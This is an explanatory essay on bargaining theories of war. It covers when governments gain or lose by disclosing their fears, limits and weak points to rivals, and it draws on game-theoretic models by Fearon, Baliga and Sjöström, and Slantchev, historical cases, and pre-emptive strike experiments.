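# When telling a rival what you fear reduces conflict, and when it invites exploitation

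## Why do rivals hide what they fear from each other?

In international politics, a threat perception is a government's belief about who may harm it, how, and how likely that is. It depends on judgements of what another government could do and what it wants to do, and both can be wrong. Rival governments each know their own fears and plans far better than they know the other's. A government that misreads its rival may frighten it without meaning to, or may press a demand that the rival would rather fight than accept. Disclosure, which means telling a rival about one's own fears, limits, intentions or weak points, in public or in private, could help prevent these mistakes. But governments usually guard this information, partly because a rival that learns how badly a war would hurt them also learns how hard it can push.

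The effect of disclosure depends on whether a government reveals its fears and intentions, its limits, or its weak points. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that in 1939 the Soviet Union wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. A government that explains a demand in this way reveals what it fears. A government discloses its limits when it says how much it would concede or at what point it would fight. On 21 July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austria-Hungary threatening Serbia or taking military measures. Governments seldom willingly disclose weak points, where they are easy to hurt or have few options. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, recounts that in 1943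 the Allied leaders saw no reasonable target in the Mediterranean except Sicily. They staged a deception to persuade the Germans that a large army stood ready to attack Greece, since the truth would have shown German commanders where to put their troops.

One statement can do more than one of these things. When Stalin voiced his worry about Leningrad, he also revealed a place where the Soviet Union was exposed.

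### Why costly wars need explaining

Explanations of why rivals hide their fears usually start with Fearon's article. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) describes how scholars, who once saw war as something states enter in search of victory, came to see it as a failure of bargaining. Both sides know before a war that they will lose something by fighting. They could agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence the war would produce, and avoid those losses. Unless governments enjoy fighting for its own sake, some settlement must therefore have been better for both, so an explanation of war between rational governments has to show what stopped them from reaching one.

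Fearon objects that most of the older explanations don't address this question. One blames anarchy, the absence of a world government that could stop states from using force. Anarchy explains why war is possible, but not why anyone would choose it when a less harmful option is available. The same objection applies to the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe, because two frightened governments still have reason to look for a deal. Another explanation is that wars break out when each side expects to gain more than it loses. But a war can be better than the status quo for both sides and still be worse for both than some settlement they have not tried. The usual account of preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one before it is too late, has a similar gap, since the rising power would rather make concessions than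 face an attack while it is weak.

Two other explanations come closer. Governments may misjudge how willing the rival is to fight, or they may disagree about who would win. Fearon illustrates the disagreement with two sides dividing $100, where a fight costs each of them $20. If both feel certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. But two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from something that one knows and the other does not, and both could gain by sharing it. Why, then, did German leaders in 1914 not ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia?

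Fearon argues that governments know things about themselves that their rivals cannot check, which he calls private information, and that they have incentives to misrepresent it. He also describes a separate cause, the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have reason to break it. This problem would exist even if both sides knew everything.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A. This is A's reservation point, the worst settlement it would accept rather than fight. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so B will let A have up to 70 before it prefers war.

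Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 therefore suits both sides at least as well as fighting. These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, which is what they save together by not fighting. Fearon measures these costs relative to how much a side cares about the prize, so a government with little at stake has high costs even if the fighting would do it little damage. Higher costs in effect mean lower resolve, or less willingness to bear the costs of fighting over an issue.

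Now let A make a single demand, which B can either accept or answer with war. If A knows B's costs, there is no war. When war would cost B 10, for example, A demands 70, and B accepts because it can do no better by fighting. But suppose war might cost B either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. A high-cost B values fighting at 40 − 30 = 10, and will accept any demand up to 90. Only demands of 70 and 90 are worth A's consideration. A demand below 70 gains A less without lowering the risk of war, and a demand between 70 and 90 carries the same risk as 90 for a smaller gain.

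| | War would cost B 10 | War would cost B 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 70 | B accepts: A gets 70, B gets 30 | B accepts: A gets 70, B gets 30 |
| A demands 90 | B fights: A expects 50, B expects 30 | B accepts: A gets 90, B gets 10 |

Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B's costs being high. Demanding 70 brings A 70 for certain. Demanding 90 brings 90 with probability *q* and otherwise a war worth 50, for an expected value of 50 + 40*q*. A expects more from demanding 90 when 50 + 40*q* > 70, or when *q* is above one half. If A thinks *q* is 0.6, it expects 74 from demanding 90, so it makes that demand and accepts a 0.4 chance of war with a low-cost B. Even if war follows, A took a sensible risk given the information it had. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the risk-return trade-off, in which a more generous offer makes peace more likely but leaves the side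 that makes it with less.

How much A fears war matters too. If war cost A 40 instead of 10, the gamble would be worth 20 + 70*q*, and A would take it only if *q* were above about 0.71. Fearon proves more generally that if B's costs can take any value in a continuous range and A's costs are small enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

### Why saying so does not help

B cannot prevent this by announcing its costs, because a high-cost B would lie. Suppose A believed the announcement and demanded 70 from a B that claimed low costs and 90 from a B that claimed high costs. A high-cost B would end up with 30 by claiming low costs, but only 10 by telling the truth. Both types would therefore claim low costs, so A would learn nothing from the claim and have no reason to believe it even when it was true. A would return to its original estimate of 0.6, demand 90 and run the same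 four-in-ten risk of war as before.

Such an announcement is cheap talk, a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and the other side cannot check. Fearon proves that in his model it changes neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war in any equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither side would gain by departing alone) where A does not pick its demand at random. He conjectured that A never picks at random in equilibrium, which would make the result cover every case, but he could not prove it. He also allows that cheap talk can matter in other kinds of bargaining, for example by signalling readiness to negotiate seriously. Only evidence about real governments can show how heavily they discount each other's words.

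Russia's warning of 21 July 1914 had little effect in Berlin, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to sound tougher than it was. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, was hiding how firmly he backed Austria because he feared making Germany look like the aggressor, and so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary, Grey, may therefore have realized too late that he needed to give a stronger warning.

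In this game, B would benefit from convincing A that war would do B little harm, but A will not believe that claim. A will readily believe an admission that war would be ruinous, since B never gains by seeming weaker than it is, but the admission never helps B. It leaves B with 20 less if A would otherwise have demanded 70, and changes nothing if A would have demanded 90 anyway. This admission is about how much B dreads a war. If B instead admits a fear that its rival is about to attack, whether that calms the rival or makes it bolder depends on what the rival wants.

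Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, examined whether this result depends on letting A issue an ultimatum. They studied every possible bargaining procedure in which either side can always walk away and fight, and found that the answer depends on what the governments are uncertain about. When they are unsure only of each other's costs of war, some procedures never end in war, but the settlement then cannot depend on what either side privately knows. In the example, a fixed division of 70 to A and 30 to B would avoid war, because both kinds of B accept it and A prefers it to war, but A has to give up the chance of getting more.

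Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose two rivals dispute something worth 100, and both know that war would cost each of them 10. Only B knows whether A would win with probability 0.9 or 0.3, and A thinks the two equally likely. A then expects 50 from fighting, while a strong B expects 60. To rule out war, a settlement would have to give B the same share whether it claimed to be strong or weak, because otherwise a weak B would claim to be strong. But no single division of 100 gives A at least 50 and a strong B at least 60, so some risk of war remains under any procedure. Fey and Ramsay show that this holds generally when the costs of war are low.

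### Showing instead of telling

Sometimes a government can prove what it knows. Lindsey describes the case of Munfordville, a Kentucky town that about 1,200 Union soldiers were holding in September 1862, during the American Civil War. Their commander, John Wilder, had refused repeated calls to surrender. When a Confederate army of about 24,000 arrived, he suspected another bluff and asked to see the army for himself. The Confederate general Simon Buckner let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered. Showing him their strength did the Confederates almost no harm, and both sides avoided a battle.

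Such proof works when the rival can't exploit what it learns. Japan could not safely offer it before its war with Russia in 1904. The Russians were confident of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in north-east Asia than Russia had about Japan's, and knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon points out that merely claiming these advantages would have persuaded nobody, and that explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

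Lindsey turned the point into a formal model. In it, both strong and weak states may prefer secrecy even when proof of their strength would be easy and convincing, because a rival that does not know where it will be attacked may defend the wrong place. In most earlier models, only weak states have something to hide, and strong ones would gladly prove their strength if they could. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, start with two governments that have no secrets from each other. Each then decides how much to invest in its military, and both have reason to keep the other uncertain about the result, even though that uncertainty creates a risk of war.

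### When honesty is not enough

Fearon's other cause of war, the commitment problem, can arise even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 100 every year, and each values next year's gains at nine-tenths of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 1,000. A war would give the winner the whole prize permanently and cost each side 100. A would win a war this year with probability 0.6, and from next year on with probability 0.8. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 100 = 300 to B. If B waits, A can cut B's share next year to what a war would then be worth to B, 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = 100, or 10 a year. Even if A handed over the entire prize this year, B would have 100 now and a future worth 90, a total of 190. That is less than 300, so B attacks now.

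Both sides would do better than by fighting this year if A could bind itself to take a fixed share between 50 and 70 every year, but A cannot make that promise believable. From next year, a war would be worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 100 = 700 to A, or 70 a year, so A would rather fight than accept less than that, and it will have good reason to ask for 90. B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. Fearon sees something like this in Germany's alarm at the growth of Russian power before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown stronger.

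A large advantage to striking first can also rule out a peaceful settlement. Suppose two rivals are dividing something worth 100, war would cost each of them 10, and A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did. A then needs at least 65 to leave B alone, and B will leave A alone only if A takes 55 or less. No division meets both conditions, even though both sides would like to avoid war. Territory can create the same problem when holding it makes a side stronger. The Finns refused Stalin the islands largely because they expected him to use the improved position to press for more. Even if they believed his fear for Leningrad was sincere, they had good reason to refuse.

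Fearon also mentions prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but thinks they are rare in practice because rivals can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots. Powell argues that indivisibility is another commitment problem, because a settlement that both sides prefer to war still exists and the difficulty is holding the loser to it.

Powell also doubts that private information explains as much about war as theorists have claimed. After several years of civil war, both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, yet they keep fighting. Learning a rival's true intentions can also be a reason to fight. In the 1930s Britain was deeply unsure of Hitler's aims, and it moved towards war as its uncertainty shrank. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating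 him."

### What the model leaves out

Fearon assumes that each state acts as a single rational person. He considered leaders who misjudge the evidence, and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear its burdens, important but outside his subject. Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, thinks these omissions matter a great deal for the Iraq War of 2003. In his account, Washington and Baghdad both deluded themselves, which is different from lacking information. He also points to domestic interest groups and the neglected cost of governing Iraq afterwards. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that a strictly rationalist account can explain the war, so the case does not settle how much the theory needs to change.

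The bargaining model also has only two parties, while other states watch real disputes. Fearon notes that a leader who settles one dispute without fighting may show other states that he is reluctant to use force, and may choose a damaging war to keep them from learning this. The United States' interventions in Korea and Vietnam are common examples. Such a leader may hide a fear that he could safely admit to his rival if no other states were watching.

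## When does admitting fear calm a rival, and when does it make the rival bolder?

In Fearon's bargaining model, a government that admits how much it dreads war gains nothing, because its rival may ask for more. A government that says it arms only because it fears its rival is admitting something different. It denies any wish to attack and implies that it would stop arming if it felt safe. A rival that believes this will expect less aggression. Some rivals would then relax, and others would see an opportunity to take advantage.

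### Fear and greed in one game

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes two governments that simultaneously choose between a hawkish act, such as developing new weapons or entering disputed territory, and a dovish one, which means holding back. A government that acts hawkishly incurs a cost *c*, and if its rival holds back it also gains *m*, the benefit of being on the offensive. A government that holds back while its rival acts hawkishly loses *d*. Each knows its own *c* but not its rival's. Baliga and Sjöström treat *m* (μ in their notation) as the motive of greed and *d* as the motive of fear.

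| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Government is hawkish | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| Government is dovish | −*d* | 0 |

Suppose a government thinks its rival will be hawkish with probability *p*. On average it gets (1 − *p*)*m* − *c* by being hawkish and −*pd* by being dovish, so it prefers to be hawkish when

*c* < *m* + *p*(*d* − *m*).

If *d* is larger than *m*, the right-hand side rises with *p*. The more aggression a government expects, the more aggressive it wants to be, so the two sides' actions are strategic complements. If *d* is smaller than *m*, the right-hand side falls as *p* rises. A government then backs off when it expects aggression and acts aggressively when it expects restraint, so the actions are strategic substitutes. The chapter's basic game has only complements, while Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* analyses both.

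A listener whose *c* is 5 initially thinks its rival will be hawkish with probability *p* = 0.6. It then hears "I arm only because I fear you", believes it, and lowers *p* to 0.3.

| | *m* = 2, *d* = 8 | *m* = 8, *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the statement, *p* = 0.6 | 5 is below 5.6: hawkish | 5 is above 4.4: dovish |
| After the statement, *p* = 0.3 | 5 is above 3.8: dovish | 5 is below 6.2: hawkish |

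When *m* is 2 and *d* is 8, the game is one of fear. The listener would never attack for profit, since it would give up 5 to gain 2. It was hawkish only because it would lose 8 if it held back and its rival did not, so it stands down once its rival looks less likely to attack.

When *m* is 8 and *d* is 2, the players are in a game of greed, where attacking a peaceful rival brings a profit of 3. The listener was holding back because it expected a fight, in which it would lose 5 and win nothing. The admission makes a fight look less likely, so the listener attacks. In both games the listener switches when *p* crosses 0.5, so a statement that only lowered *p* from 0.9 to 0.6 would not have changed its choice.

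Some governments would not react to any statement. A government is hawkish if its *c* is below both *m* and *d*, and dovish if its *c* is above both, whatever it expects.

It also matters that the statement lowered *p*, because news that a rival is frightened can raise it, since frightened governments sometimes strike first. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Corcyra, which sought Athenian help against Corinth, an ally of Sparta, before the Peloponnesian War. The envoys told the Athenians that Sparta was already preparing for war out of fear of Athens, and that Athens should move first. The Athenians agreed to intervene. So to calm a rival in a game of fear, a government has to convince the rival that it is motivated only by fear and will hold back if the rival does.

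A government may not know whether its rival is fearful or greedy. Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that may have weapons of mass destruction and a major power that may attack it. A fearful major power is more inclined to attack if it thinks the country probably has the weapons, so an unarmed country should let that power's inspectors in. A greedy one is more inclined to attack if it thinks the country probably doesn't have them, so an armed country should show it the weapons. If the small country can't tell which kind of power it faces, revealing that it is armed or that it is unarmed may lead to an attack.

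Suppose a greedy power will not attack a small country if it thinks the chance that the country has weapons is at least 0.3, and a fearful power will attack only if it thinks the chance is at least 0.6. The small country can then avoid attack by running a weapons programme with a 0.3 chance of success and never revealing the result. Baliga and Sjöström point out that Saddam Hussein did not reveal the truth in the early 1990s, when he had such weapons, or in the late 1990s, when he did not.

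### How fear spreads and how talk can stop it

In a game of fear, a minority of aggressive governments can make all the others hawkish. Let *m* be 2 and *d* be 8, and suppose a government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7. The 29 per cent of governments with costs below 2 are hawkish for profit. Everyone must therefore put *p* at 0.29 or more, which makes governments with costs up to 3.7 hawkish too. Those make up 53 per cent, so *p* rises again and governments with costs up to 5.2 become hawkish, then those with costs up to 6.4, and then all the rest. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, because Hobbes argued that people content to live within modest bounds must attack in self-defence as long as some others enjoy conquest.

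If costs run from 0 to 10 instead, governments with costs above 8 are dovish whatever they expect. Fear then spreads only to governments with costs of 5 or less. Half of all governments are hawkish, although only a fifth would be hawkish for profit.

Games of greed have a different chain reaction, in which the more timid governments back down because they fear the most aggressive ones, and this encourages others to press forward. Uncertainty can help keep the peace here, since a greedy government has a reason to hold back if it isn't sure its rival will back down.

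Two governments might try to escape the Hobbesian trap by talking first. Every government, even the most aggressive, wants its rival to be dovish, so each seems to have reason to send whatever message sounds most reassuring. Cheap talk fails in Fearon's model for much the same reason. But governments in a game of fear also want to know what their rival is about to do, so that they can match it, and some care about this more than others. Baliga and Sjöström use this difference to construct an equilibrium in which each government says "Hawk" or "Dove" before acting, and the messages carry information.

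| Type of government | What it says | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Very tough (lowest costs) | "Dove" | Hawkish whatever the rival says |
| Fairly tough | "Hawk" | Dovish if the rival says "Hawk", hawkish if the rival says "Dove" |
| Peaceable (highest costs) | "Dove" | Dovish if the rival says "Dove", hawkish if the rival says "Hawk" |

Peaceable governments say "Dove" because they want to live in peace with others like themselves, and very tough ones say it to exploit the peaceable ones. A fairly tough government prefers to say "Hawk" because it can then predict what its rival will do. If it said "Dove" and its rival did too, it would not know whether the rival was peaceable or very tough. If both say "Hawk", each knows that the other is not one of the most aggressive types, and both hold back. If only one says it, both act hawkishly, which hurts both but leaves neither open to exploitation.

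This interrupts the chain reaction because fear spreads from the very tough to the peaceable through the fairly tough, who have now identified themselves. A peaceable government that hears "Dove" faces only a small risk that its rival is very tough, and it is willing to take that risk.

Suppose the cost of being hawkish is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across governments, *m* is 1 and *d* is 200. Without talk, every government is hawkish, even though only one in a hundred would be hawkish for profit. With talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations class governments with costs below about 7 as very tough and those with costs above about 19 as peaceable. A peaceable government that hears "Dove" faces a very tough rival about 8 per cent of the time. Two governments picked at random stay at peace about 68 per cent of the time, compared with never when there is no talk.

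The figure approaches 100 per cent as *m* shrinks towards zero. If *m* is large, the equilibrium breaks down because too many governments are out for gain for any message to create trust. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a mediator might help in some of these cases but leave the question open. A statement like "I arm only because I fear you" can therefore do some good, even though a dishonest government would make it too, as long as dishonest governments are rare and both sides are in a game of fear.

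### How third parties provoke conflict

Talk can also make a game of fear worse, even when it seems that both sides could ignore it. Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in country A who wants A's government to be hawkish and B's to be dovish. The extremist knows A's cost of acting hawkishly, which B does not, and can only make a public statement. Both governments know exactly what the extremist wants.

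But the extremist gains from a provocation only if it tips A's government from dovish to hawkish. If A would be hawkish or dovish regardless, a provocation would just make B more aggressive. So when B sees a provocation, it can infer that A is about to be hawkish, and it becomes hawkish in response, which forces A to be hawkish too.

With *m* at 2, *d* at 8 and costs running evenly from 0 to 10, the effects are as follows.

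| | A is hawkish if its cost is below | B is hawkish if its cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| No extremist | 5 | 5 |
| Extremist stays quiet | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Extremist provokes | 6.8 | 8 |

Even when the extremist stays silent, both sides become more hawkish. B learns from the silence that A is not one of the waverers whom a provocation would have tipped, and all of those waverers would have held back without the extremist. Across all cases, the extremist's presence lowers the chance that both governments hold back from 25 per cent to about 13 per cent.

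Baliga and Sjöström cite Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada, and the December 2001 attack on the Indian Parliament by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. After that attack, India mobilized for war, and President Musharraf moved Pakistani troops to the Indian border from the Afghan border, where they had gone after the September 11 attacks.

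Neither government can gain by ignoring a provocation on its own, because it expects the other to react. Agreeing to ignore it together is also difficult, since each would urge calm whatever it was planning. A leader who does not respond may also look weak at home.

In a game of greed, a pacifist has influence but a hawkish extremist does not. Suppose A's government would be hawkish but fears a fight. A public peace campaign in A encourages B to be hawkish, and A's government backs down. B is better off, and A's government would ban the campaign if it could. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which proposed that its own side disarm even if that meant giving in to communism. In a game of fear, a pacifist has no influence. A pacifist always wants both governments to be calm and would always say the same thing, so neither government could learn anything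 from it.

### When talk does not restore cooperation

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments are unsure of each other's motives. In Acharya and Ramsay's *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), they are unsure whether military technology favours the attacker or the defender, which affects both of them. If it favours the attacker, each does better by defecting (acting aggressively) whatever the other does. If it favours the defender, each would like to cooperate as long as the other does. Each government has its own estimate of the balance, which may be slightly wrong.

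Acharya and Ramsay prove that neither government ever cooperates, however accurate the estimates are and however strongly they favour the defender. If any government did cooperate, there would be a least reassuring estimate at which it would do so. A government with that estimate would think it as likely as not that its rival's estimate was less reassuring, in which case the rival would defect. So it would see at best an even chance that the rival would cooperate. Acharya and Ramsay assume that a government loses more by cooperating alone than it gives up by defecting against a cooperator, so an even chance is not enough. The government would therefore defect, which contradicts the assumption that it would cooperate at that estimate.

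Both governments may be certain that defence has the advantage, and certain that the other is certain of it, but a little doubt further along this chain of beliefs about beliefs is enough. Acharya and Ramsay see the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how their rivals see them.

They then let the governments talk. In a version where the estimates take only whole-number values, no form of cheap talk leads to cooperation. In two versions where the estimates vary continuously, talk doesn't help if only one side can speak and has a finite number of messages. It also doesn't help if both can speak, each has two messages, and a government gives up little by defecting against a cooperator (for their proof, less than a seventh of what it would lose by cooperating alone). They haven't proved that talk always fails in these two versions, and they don't know whether a richer exchange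 would work.

In both games, each government always wants its rival to hold back, so that assumption does not explain why the papers disagree. They disagree because the uncertainty in each game is different. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, each government has its own cost, and governments with different costs want different things from a conversation, so a fairly tough government will say "Hawk" when others would not. In Acharya and Ramsay's game, the governments differ only in what they have learned about a common situation, so they lack the differences in motive that would lead some to speak frankly while others bluff.

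Telling a rival "I arm only because I fear you" can address doubts about your motives. It is of little use if the rival already believes you but thinks that whoever moves first will win. Acharya and Ramsay say that their assumptions fit the start of the First World War but not the Second, when the doubt was about Germany's aims. In 1914 Russia assured Germany that the Russian mobilization was not directed against it. Baliga and Sjöström recount that Germany attacked France anyway, because its war plan required defeating France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilize.

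Acharya and Ramsay's result also depends on how risky cooperation is. If a government loses enough by defecting against a rival that cooperates, a 50% chance that the rival will cooperate may be enough for it to cooperate too, and the two sides can then cooperate without any talk. Acharya and Ramsay suspect that costly signals would often work where cheap talk does not.

Admitting fear can also correct a rival's mistake about how its own acts look. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) gives the example of Athens building up its navy in the belief that Sparta sees this as upholding the status quo, when Sparta sees it as aggressive. The paper calls this a misunderstanding and reserves the word "mistrust" for doubts about what the other side wants or how strong it is. If Sparta said that the ships frightened it, Athens would at least learn how Sparta saw them, whatever it then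 chose to do.

### Experiments on pre-emptive attack

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, designed a game to test whether people attack out of fear when they have nothing to gain. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes its rules. Two players each started with 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds in which they could press a button. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and the power to strike back. If neither pressed, both kept all their money, so an attacker always ended up with less than if neither had pressed. The players could not see each other's choices or send messages, and Simunovic adds in *The Preemptive Strike Game* that they knew nothing about each other.

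Almost half of the players attacked when both could attack. When only one player could attack, and so had nothing to fear, 1 of 26 did. This difference is the best evidence that the attacks came from fear rather than spite. In a separate comparison, 32 per cent attacked someone from another group and 29 per cent attacked someone from their own, a difference that could be due to chance. The experimenters formed the groups arbitrarily, so the result may not apply to peoples with a history of conflict.

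In the 2017 paper's repeat of the game, 176 students at Hokkaido University started with 1,000 yen and lost only 500 if their partner attacked. This time 19.3 per cent attacked, and the rate was the same towards both groups. The smaller loss corresponds to a lower *d*, which should make attacking less attractive in a game of fear. But the two experiments had different participants, so comparing them can't show how much of the drop in attacks came from the smaller loss.

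*The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* found a less clear-cut split. In that replication, 56.5 per cent of players attacked when both could strike, and 32.4 per cent attacked when their partner could not. Fear would then account for about 24 percentage points, and something else, perhaps spite or curiosity, for the rest. Another version added a blue button that players could press to limit their own losses. When both players could strike, 46 per cent pressed it and only 13 per cent attacked. It seems that many people who attack out of fear would rather protect themselves another way if they could.

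In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) describe a game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any point. The victim loses all its earnings, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike. Abbink and de Haan ran four treatments to separate spite, fear of spite, and trust. They found no "pure nastiness" but a strong fear of it, and considerably less hostility where players trusted each other. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) report in *Arms Races and Conflict* that fear led up to 80 per cent of players in the earlier game to strike, although striking brought no material gain. The 2014 study compared motives, so it doesn't show how exchanging messages would have affected play.

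Abbink, Dong and Huang extended the game so that players could buy "rockets", and only a player with more rockets than their rival could strike without being destroyed too. When players could not see how many rockets the other had, they struck much less often but bought about as many rockets. Strikes rose sharply when one side began with a lead of half a rocket.

Nir Halevy, who studies organizational behaviour at Stanford, used a game to test which emotions lead people to attack (Chipman 2017, *The Value of Hope*). Two players each got $3 if neither pressed a button within a minute. If someone did, the first to press got $2.50 and the other got 50 cents. Before playing, some participants did an exercise that made them feel a particular emotion. Of those who felt hopeful, 31 per cent attacked, compared with 49 per cent of those who felt afraid, 51 per cent of those who felt happy and 50 per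 cent of the control group.

Halevy concluded that a lack of hope predicts such attacks better than fear does. This is compatible with the conflict game, in which "fear" means expecting an attack and wanting to avoid the loss, because making people feel afraid need not change what they expect their partner to do. In other experiments, more people struck first when Halevy raised the actual risk of attack. He doubts that the results extend to governments, whose procedures may outweigh the passing emotions of the people in them.

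In the games with a single decision, the experimenters removed greed as a motive by making attacks unprofitable even against a partner who holds back. These experiments show that fear alone can produce attacks. They don't measure how often greed does so outside the laboratory, or test what happens when one player tells the other it is afraid.

*War or Peace?* comes somewhat closer because its participants learned about relations between the two sides before they played. The researchers had 127 American adults watch excerpts from CNN and then play the button game against Chinese or Japanese partners. Those who saw favourable coverage of economic ties between the United States and China attacked Chinese partners less often, but the coverage had no such effect on how they treated Japanese partners. Unfavourable coverage made Americans angrier about China's rise and more likely to attack. Participants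 said they would be unlikely to attack a partner who could not strike back, which again suggests self-defence. But the information came from a television network, which participants had less reason to suspect of bluffing than a government has to suspect its rival.

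## What can a rival do with knowledge of your limits and weak points?

A government that admits fear can calm a rival by changing what the rival expects it to do. But if the government reveals how much it would concede or where it is vulnerable, the rival can use that information to set its demands, plan a war, or seek more concessions later. This is true even if the rival already believes that the government means no harm.

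In Fearon's bargaining model, a state that admits war would hurt it more than its rival thought allows the rival to demand more. If A thinks B would lose only 10 by fighting, A demands 70. Once B admits that it would lose 30, A can demand 90 at no risk.

Military planners can use knowledge of a rival's strengths as well as its weaknesses. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviet Union would find a remedy, such as quieter submarines. According to Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), a spy ring revealed this ability, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

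A rival who knows your weak points knows where to strike. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, in the early 1980s to interfere with the systems Soviet leaders used to control their forces, including nuclear forces. It relied on flaws that Soviet engineers could have fixed fairly easily if they had known the Americans had found them.

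The third danger appears later, when a concession has made the rival stronger. Suppose that B, whose war costs are 30, lets A have 90 out of 100, and that the land it gives up includes a mountain pass. Without the pass, A could not get more, since B would rather fight than accept less than 10. But if the pass raises A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.7, fighting is worth 0.3 × 100 − 30 = 0 to B, and A can demand the rest. A government that expects this has reason to refuse the first demand, as Finland did when Stalin demanded the islands near Leningrad.

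### Why a strong side may hide its strength

In Lindsey's model, a strong state may prefer secrecy because its rival may then defend the wrong place. Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, adds that a strong side may ask for less than it could get so that its rival will think it weak.

In Slantchev's model, a challenger makes a single demand. The challenger knows whether it is strong or weak, but its opponent does not. The opponent can accept the demand, fight with the forces it already has, or spend resources to prepare and then fight. Preparing is worthwhile only against a strong challenger. A strong challenger therefore wants to look strong during bargaining, so that the opponent concedes more, but if they are going to fight, it wants to have looked weak, so that the opponent is unprepared.

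Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. A strong challenger wins with probability 0.9 against an unprepared opponent and 0.6 against a prepared one. A weak challenger wins with probability 0.1 against an unprepared opponent and never beats a prepared one. Preparing costs the opponent 15, and the opponent initially believes there is a 40 per cent chance that the challenger is strong. The model then has an equilibrium in which the challenger makes one of two demands.

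| | Demand of 40 | Demand of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | A weak challenger always, a strong one half the time | A strong challenger the other half of the time |
| Opponent's estimate that the challenger is strong | 25 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Chance that the opponent refuses | 50 per cent | About 71 per cent |
| How the opponent then fights | Unprepared | Prepared |
| What war is worth to a strong challenger | 80 | 50 |
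| What a strong challenger gets on average | 60 | 60 |

The demand of 85 is a costly signal, meaning an act that a side with other intentions or less strength would be worse off copying. A weak challenger averages 20 by asking for 40 but would average about 17 by demanding 85, because it would usually end up in a war it could not win. The opponent therefore believes that anyone who demands 85 is strong. But the opponent also prepares for war, so the strong challenger faces a harder fight if war comes.

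A strong challenger does equally well by asking for 40. It hopes the opponent will refuse and fight unprepared, since even a war against a prepared opponent would give it more than 40. But it can't do this every time. If it did, the opponent would still think it 40 per cent likely to be strong after hearing the modest demand, and preparing is worthwhile once that estimate passes 25 per cent.

A strong challenger pretends to be weak less often as surprise becomes more valuable. If its chance of beating an unprepared opponent rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the opponent will prepare once it thinks the challenger is more than 20 per cent likely to be strong. The strong challenger can then hide its strength only about three-eighths of the time. Slantchev also finds equilibria in which the modest demand carries no risk of war, and the strong challenger makes it to avoid the risk of demanding more.

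So an opponent cannot safely conclude that a rival is weak because it has not done something costly to prove its strength. A modest demand is some evidence of weakness, and in the example it lowers the opponent's estimate of the chance that the rival is strong from 40 to 25 per cent, but a strong rival may make one too. The strong rival's warnings also fail to deter, because anything that made them convincing would give away the surprise.

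Hiding strength can also make it harder for a government to judge its rival's strength. If the government has persuaded its rival that it is weak, the rival may act with great confidence. The government cannot then treat that confidence as a sign of real strength, because it knows that its own deception caused it. Slantchev thinks that only fighting may then correct the two sides' expectations.

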